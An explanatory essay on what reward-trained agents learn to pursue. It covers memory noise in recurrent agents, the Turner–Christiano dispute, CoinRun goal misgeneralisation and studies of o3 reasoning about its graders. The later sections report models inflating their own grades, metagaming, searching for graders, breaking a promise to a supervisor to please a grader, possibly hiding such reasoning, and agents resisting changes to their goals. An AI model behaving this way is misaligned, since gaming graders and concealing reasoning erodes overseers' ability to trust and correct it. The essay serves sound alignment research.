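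This makes them vulnerable to a single bad observation. In a small experiment on CartPole, Wang and colleagues recorded a normal run by a trained LRU agent, added random noise to one image and passed the run through the network again. The noise had lasting effects on the value estimates. In one case, it changed the agent's preferred action 50 steps later. In another, the preferred action stayed the same, but 100 steps later the estimates were negative. The researchers call this poisoning and describe the experiment as a proof of concept. Poisoning could matter for a robot that trains in a simulator, because its real camera will eventually produce an image unlike any in training.

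A memory that retains early cues for a long time also retains noise. If a number in the hidden state keeps 99% of its value at each step, 8% of an early cue remains after 256 steps, which may be enough for a trained network to read. But 61% of a burst of noise also remains after 50 steps, and 37% after 100. A number that keeps only 90% per step loses more than 99% of both the noise and the cue within 50 steps. A gate can do better by closing when an observation is irrelevant, but training does little to teach it to close on a kind of noise that never occurred in training. A policy with a window of ten observations would be free of a noisy observation after ten steps, but would also have lost any cue that arrived with it.

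## Whether an agent comes to pursue reward itself

Memory can help an agent earn reward, but an agent that earns a lot of reward isn't necessarily pursuing it. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. After training, the robot finds the button unattended. It will keep putting rubbish in the bin if it has learned to pursue a tidy room, but press the button if it has learned to pursue reward. Its behaviour in training would have been the same either way.

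The button example is adapted from Turner (2022), *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay that started a long dispute among AI safety researchers. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. An agent can meet this definition without any internal representation of reward.

The phrase "reinforcement learning agent" can mean an agent trained with reward or an agent that tries to maximise reward. A commenter on Hubinger (2019), *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, proposed calling the first an "RL-trained agent" and the second a "reward-maximizer". AIXI, a theoretical agent that receives reward as an input, is a reward-maximizer by definition. The dispute is over whether training with reward makes other agents reward-maximizers too.

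### The argument that it does not

The argument against has four steps:

1. While it acts, the policy receives observations, and reward is not among them.
2. A policy can't pursue something it has no access to.
3. Reward strengthens whatever in the policy led to the rewarded action. If the robot was responding to rubbish, training strengthens its responses to rubbish.
4. The trained agent therefore pursues things that accompanied reward in training, such as rubbish in bins, and not reward itself.

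The claims about access come from an earlier essay, *Utility ≠ Reward* (Mikulik, 2019). Mikulik points out that the learning algorithm uses reward only between actions, to adjust the policy, and concludes that "one cannot be pursuing something one has no direct access to". Turner relies mainly on the third step, arguing that reward doesn't automatically create thoughts about reward, so training has no such thoughts to strengthen unless the agent already acts partly for the sake of reward.

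Turner has narrowed the argument since publishing it. Turner originally claimed that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but withdrew this as a general claim about policy gradients in a November 2022 correction, claiming only that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. A note from September 2023 limits the essay to *model-free* policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, which train a policy without learning a model of the environment.

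Some theorems guarantee that an agent eventually learns the policy that earns the most reward, including any reward from pressing the button. Turner replies that these theorems assume the agent keeps trying every action, which no real-world agent could safely do. If an agent never presses the button, it doesn't receive the reward that would reinforce pressing it.

Turner doesn't claim that agents will be indifferent to reward. He expects them to value it to some degree, but as a secondary goal.

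### Pursuing a reward that the policy does not observe

Some agents observe their reward and others don't, depending on the design. RL² and similar agents receive it as an input at every step. A video game may also show a running score, which records past rewards, so even a memoryless agent that learns from the screen can see how much reward it has received so far. It can't tell from one frame whether its last action raised the score, because that would require comparing two frames.

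A policy can pursue reward without receiving it. A student can aim for a high mark before seeing the mark if they have some idea of what examiners reward. Similarly, a policy can choose the action that its weights associate with high reward. As shown earlier, though, that action can't carry information about an unseen reward beyond what the observation provides.

Those weights could contain detailed knowledge of how the training works. For example, a policy that recognises a programming exercise might write code to satisfy the tests that usually come with such exercises, although it never sees the tests or the score. The policy doesn't need memory to do this if the current observation shows what kind of exercise it is.

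Mikulik allows that, at best, the policy may have an accurate internal representation of the reward. A policy without direct access to the reward could therefore still pursue it, if training produces such a representation and makes the policy's choices depend on it.

### Whether training favours it

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in the comments on Turner's essay that an agent will often come to pursue reward itself. If an agent understands the world well, choosing actions that it expects to lead to reward will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, because reward signals are imperfect. A human rater may, for instance, give a higher score to work that looks finished than to work that is finished.

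Steve Byrnes replied that reward may closely match task completion early in training, and the agent may come to pursue the task. If the agent is capable enough to understand its situation by the time reward and task completion diverge, it may avoid experiences that would change its goal. Lukas Finnveden thought this plausible if reward matched the task almost perfectly except in a few extreme cases, such as seizing control of the reward. He thought it less plausible if small mismatches were constant, because an agent could then always do slightly better by considering what would earn the most reward.

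We can see what the policy gradient does in a simple case. A memoryless agent chooses between a left and a right lever, one of which pays 1. A display above each lever shows the reward it is about to pay, 1 or 0. Let p be the weight that the policy gives to a lever for being on the left, and d the weight that it gives to the number on the display. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), the probability of choosing the paying lever is

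σ(p + d) if the left lever pays, and σ(d − p) if the right lever pays.

Suppose the left lever gives the reward in every training round. The expected reward is σ(p + d), which rises equally fast with p and d, so if both weights start at 0, they stay equal. If the right lever then starts to give the reward, the agent chooses it with probability σ(0) = 1/2. Training has given the agent an equal tendency to go left and to follow the displayed reward, because both always led to the same lever.

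In a real network, one of these tendencies is usually easier to learn. If the input for "left" were twice as strong as the input from the display, its effect on the choice would grow four times as fast, and the agent would mostly keep going left after the change.

Now suppose the inputs are equally strong but the right lever pays in 2% of training rounds. The expected reward is

J = 0.98 σ(p + d) + 0.02 σ(d − p).

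When training follows the gradient, p + d grows at a rate of 1.96 σ′(p + d) and d − p at a rate of 0.04 σ′(d − p), where σ′ is the slope of σ. Both start at 0, so the agent learns to choose correctly in the rare rounds just as it does in the common ones, but 49 times more slowly. With enough training, it follows the display in both kinds of round. This supports Finnveden's point that small but regular mismatches matter.

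The order of learning also matters, because a habit learned before the displays are installed can keep the agent from pursuing displayed reward for a long time. Suppose the agent has already learned to go left by then, with p = 5, so it goes left 99.3% of the time. The gradient for d is about 38 times smaller than it would be for an untrained agent, and in rounds where the right lever gives the reward, the agent tries that lever only 0.7% of the time.

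These cases help clarify another exchange in the same comments. Wei Dai suggested that if an agent received its reward as an input and considered whether to increase that number, a small change to its weights in favour of increasing it would raise its expected reward, so training would make that change. Quintin Pope objected that the algorithm isn't that clever, and that there is no gradient towards something the agent hasn't explored. Matthew Gray, who writes as Vaniver, thought there plainly was such a gradient.

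In the lever example, Gray is right about any weight that already influences the choice, because the gradient for d is positive from the first rewarded round even though the agent has never "considered" pursuing the display. Pope is right about actions the agent never takes. Turner replied that simpler habits learned earlier would leave little gradient for reward-directed thinking, as happens here when p is 5.

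A capable agent might also resist the change on purpose. In Turner's example, an agent has learned to seek raspberries, which give a reward of 1 each. It refuses to enter a maze with a blueberry worth 100 because it foresees that the reward would make it seek blueberries instead. Jacob Cannell objected that an agent able to predict this effect could also predict the larger reward, and would go and get it. Turner answered that people learned to avoid vices long before they knew about reward circuits in the brain. This disagreement concerns only agents that can predict how training will change them.

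Turner also points to humans, who learn from reward but usually don't make it their main goal. Christiano considers this weak evidence, because human brains seem to do much besides learning from reward. He finds Turner's argument from evolution much stronger: evolution selected humans for reproductive success without producing people who try to maximise it. But he replies that people do seem to want fit grandchildren fairly strongly.

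### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on what reward-trained agents learn to pursue uses a simple game called CoinRun. A character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ended the episode. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

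The agents were memoryless because their networks had no recurrent parts and received the current screen image without earlier frames. The image did not include the reward. The researchers trained the agents with PPO for 200 million steps, so the experiment falls within the scope of Turner's argument.

When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*: the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. They found the same pattern in three other games:

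| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent usually did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

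In the last game, only opening chests gave a reward, and each chest used up one key, so half the keys in the test were useless. A corner of the screen showed the keys the agent held. Occasionally, an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in this display.

An agent can collect a misplaced coin just because the coin is in its way. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Counting collected coins would therefore greatly overstate the agent's interest in them.

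Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. An agent that always ran right, and collected 55.5% of the randomly placed coins by accident, would lose less than 1% of its total training reward. As in the lever example, a small difference in reward was enough to change what the agent learned to pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports another replication, in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

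The agents also had a critic to predict future reward. Langosco and colleagues showed it 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. It predicted much more reward at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference. So the critic, too, had learned to rely on the end of the level.

The policy and the critic had learned different things. In a test where the agent could pass through the end wall, the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. But the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. If it had been choosing actions to reach the position its critic rated highest, it would have stopped or turned back.

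CoinRun shows that rewarding an agent for one thing can train it to pursue another, even with a correct reward function. It is weaker evidence that agents don't pursue reward. In training, the coin and the end of the level always appeared together, so the agent had no way to tell which of them produced the reward. An agent that pursued reward but believed it came from reaching the end would behave the same way.

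The experiment also doesn't show that a lack of memory caused the failure. The coin was visible on the screen, and the same memoryless design learned to go to it once the training levels varied. Langosco and colleagues didn't test a recurrent agent. Memory would have let an agent go back for a coin that had passed out of view, but the original training levels gave it no reason to learn this. The 2023 replication describes an agent that did return for the coin, after it had continued learning on the new levels without any reward.

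### Changing the reward that an agent observes

Hubinger proposed a more direct test in 2019. The researcher trains an agent that receives the reward from its previous step as part of its observation. After training, the researcher changes the displayed reward so it no longer matches the original, and measures which of the two the agent earns. For comparison, other agents either receive no reward in their input or see in advance the reward for each available action.

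Hubinger interprets the possible results as follows:

- If the agent keeps earning the original reward and ignores the new one, training has built the goal into its weights. Hubinger calls this *internalization*.
- If it earns the new reward and loses the original one, its goal depends on something that it reads from its environment. Hubinger calls this *modeling*, and considers it the interesting case.
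- If it does badly on both, Hubinger also counts this as internalization. It could equally mean that the altered input confused the agent.

The second result could be good or bad for safety. An agent that takes its goal from its surroundings may be easy to correct, since people can change what it reads. But an agent that understands what its trainers reward might comply only as long as doing so serves some other goal.

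Hubinger suggests using a recurrent network or a transformer so that the agent can keep track of its return over many steps. A memoryless agent that sees only its last reward may fail to pursue a new reward because it can't work out how to earn it. CoinRun would be unsuitable without changes, because the episode ends when the agent earns its only reward. The displayed reward would therefore be 0 whenever the agent had to act. The agent would need memory that lasts from one episode to the next, as in RL².

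A memoryless agent, such as the lever agent above, can still take part in the version that shows rewards in advance. By Hubinger's standard, the lever agent follows the displayed reward if d is much larger than p.

Even a clear result would not fully show what the agent pursues. The earlier agent, which chooses between two arms, stays with an arm after a reward and switches after none. When someone reverses its displayed reward, the display shows an average of 9.5, but the agent actually earns 0.5. Although it seems to pursue the display, an agent that pursued the payments would have learned the same rule, because in training the display always showed which arm paid. A test could distinguish these goals only if the agent had some other evidence of the payments, such as coins dropping into a tray. If the tray and the display had always agreed in training, the result would again depend on which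 was easier to learn from.

It is unclear whether anyone has carried out Hubinger's test in full. The experiments described earlier that reversed the scores in a language model's context are similar, but the researchers had not first trained the models with those scores visible. The closest experiment, from 2026, changes what a language model believes about its reward.

### Language models that reason about their graders

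Language models differ from the CoinRun agents in two ways that Turner's essay mentions but doesn't analyse in detail. They learn from a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have learned what rewards, tests and graders are. They also train on many kinds of task. Turner acknowledged that with a broad enough range, every task might reinforce thinking about reward, whereas a habit specific to one task would be reinforced only by that task.

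*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes an experiment in which models set their own reward. The model writes an answer and gives itself a grade between 0 and 1, which becomes its reward. A grade of 1 always produces the highest reward, even for nonsense, and the models inflated their grades. This behavior fits Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, but it doesn't require any understanding of reward, because the policy gradient strengthens high grades directly, as it would any other output that led to high reward.

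Evidence from the models' written reasoning is harder to explain this way. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied OpenAI's o3 during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. Over this period, the model increasingly reasoned about how a task might be scored or monitored, which they call *metagaming*. The increase appeared in tests of both alignment and ability, and longer reasoning didn't explain it. The model also searched more often for the grader in its working environment.

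Later safety training reduced such reasoning from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% in a test where the model could falsify records, but increased it from 23.5% to 54.5% in a test that gave the model a reason to underperform on purpose. The researchers warn that in the first test, the model may have stopped writing such thoughts down while still acting on them. They confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT responses they sampled from ordinary use.

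The related post *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* (2026) put a hint about the reward in the prompt. The instructions called for either an odd or an even number, while the hint indicated that the grader rewarded the other kind. Late in capabilities training, the model followed the hint more often than earlier, even when it had to decode the hint from an obscure programming language. It sometimes did so even after a warning that people would review its reasoning, and in some cases it concluded the warning was a bluff.

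A prompt of this kind can look like a test, and the model may do whatever it thinks the testers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed the model's beliefs through its weights. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and another party prefers the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. They then gave both copies the same tasks and compared their choices.

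The documents need to include the opposing preference. In preliminary tests, they described only one party's preference, and the models inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that wrote in the grader's preferred style might therefore have been trying to please the user.

If f is the rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it, and g is the rate when the grader opposes it, the measure is the difference in log-odds:

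Δ = log[f / (1 − f)] − log[g / (1 − g)]

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. It identified the right party in most cases, though the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

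They then tested four versions of o3 saved during its capabilities training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, whether the grader was in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The increase was clear in some sets of tasks and uncertain in others. Results changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

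The effect also appeared when honesty was at stake. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the work only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

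In each case, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The prompt contained neither preference, so the model was acting on knowledge in its weights. This is strong evidence against the claim that a policy can't act on a reward it doesn't observe. It also supports Christiano's expectation that training can favour such behaviour in a model that understands its situation.

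Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In Python exercises, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that another group had trained to exploit its tests. For a second open model, Kimi K2.5, the corresponding figures were 2 and 15. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing the internal representation of the grader in its model Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the model had evidently been using the representation to score higher.

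None of this shows that the models value reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues define *reward-seeking* as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, whatever the reason. A model might do this because a high score is its final goal, or because it protects some other goal, for instance by preventing further changes to the model's weights. A commenter on the odd-and-even experiment argued that a model with a hidden long-term aim would be unlikely to take such obvious bait. One of the post's authors replied that the late version of o3 had not yet had any safety training, so it had little reason to think that visible misbehaviour would count against it. The author thought nobody could yet tell which kind of reward-seeking the model had learned.
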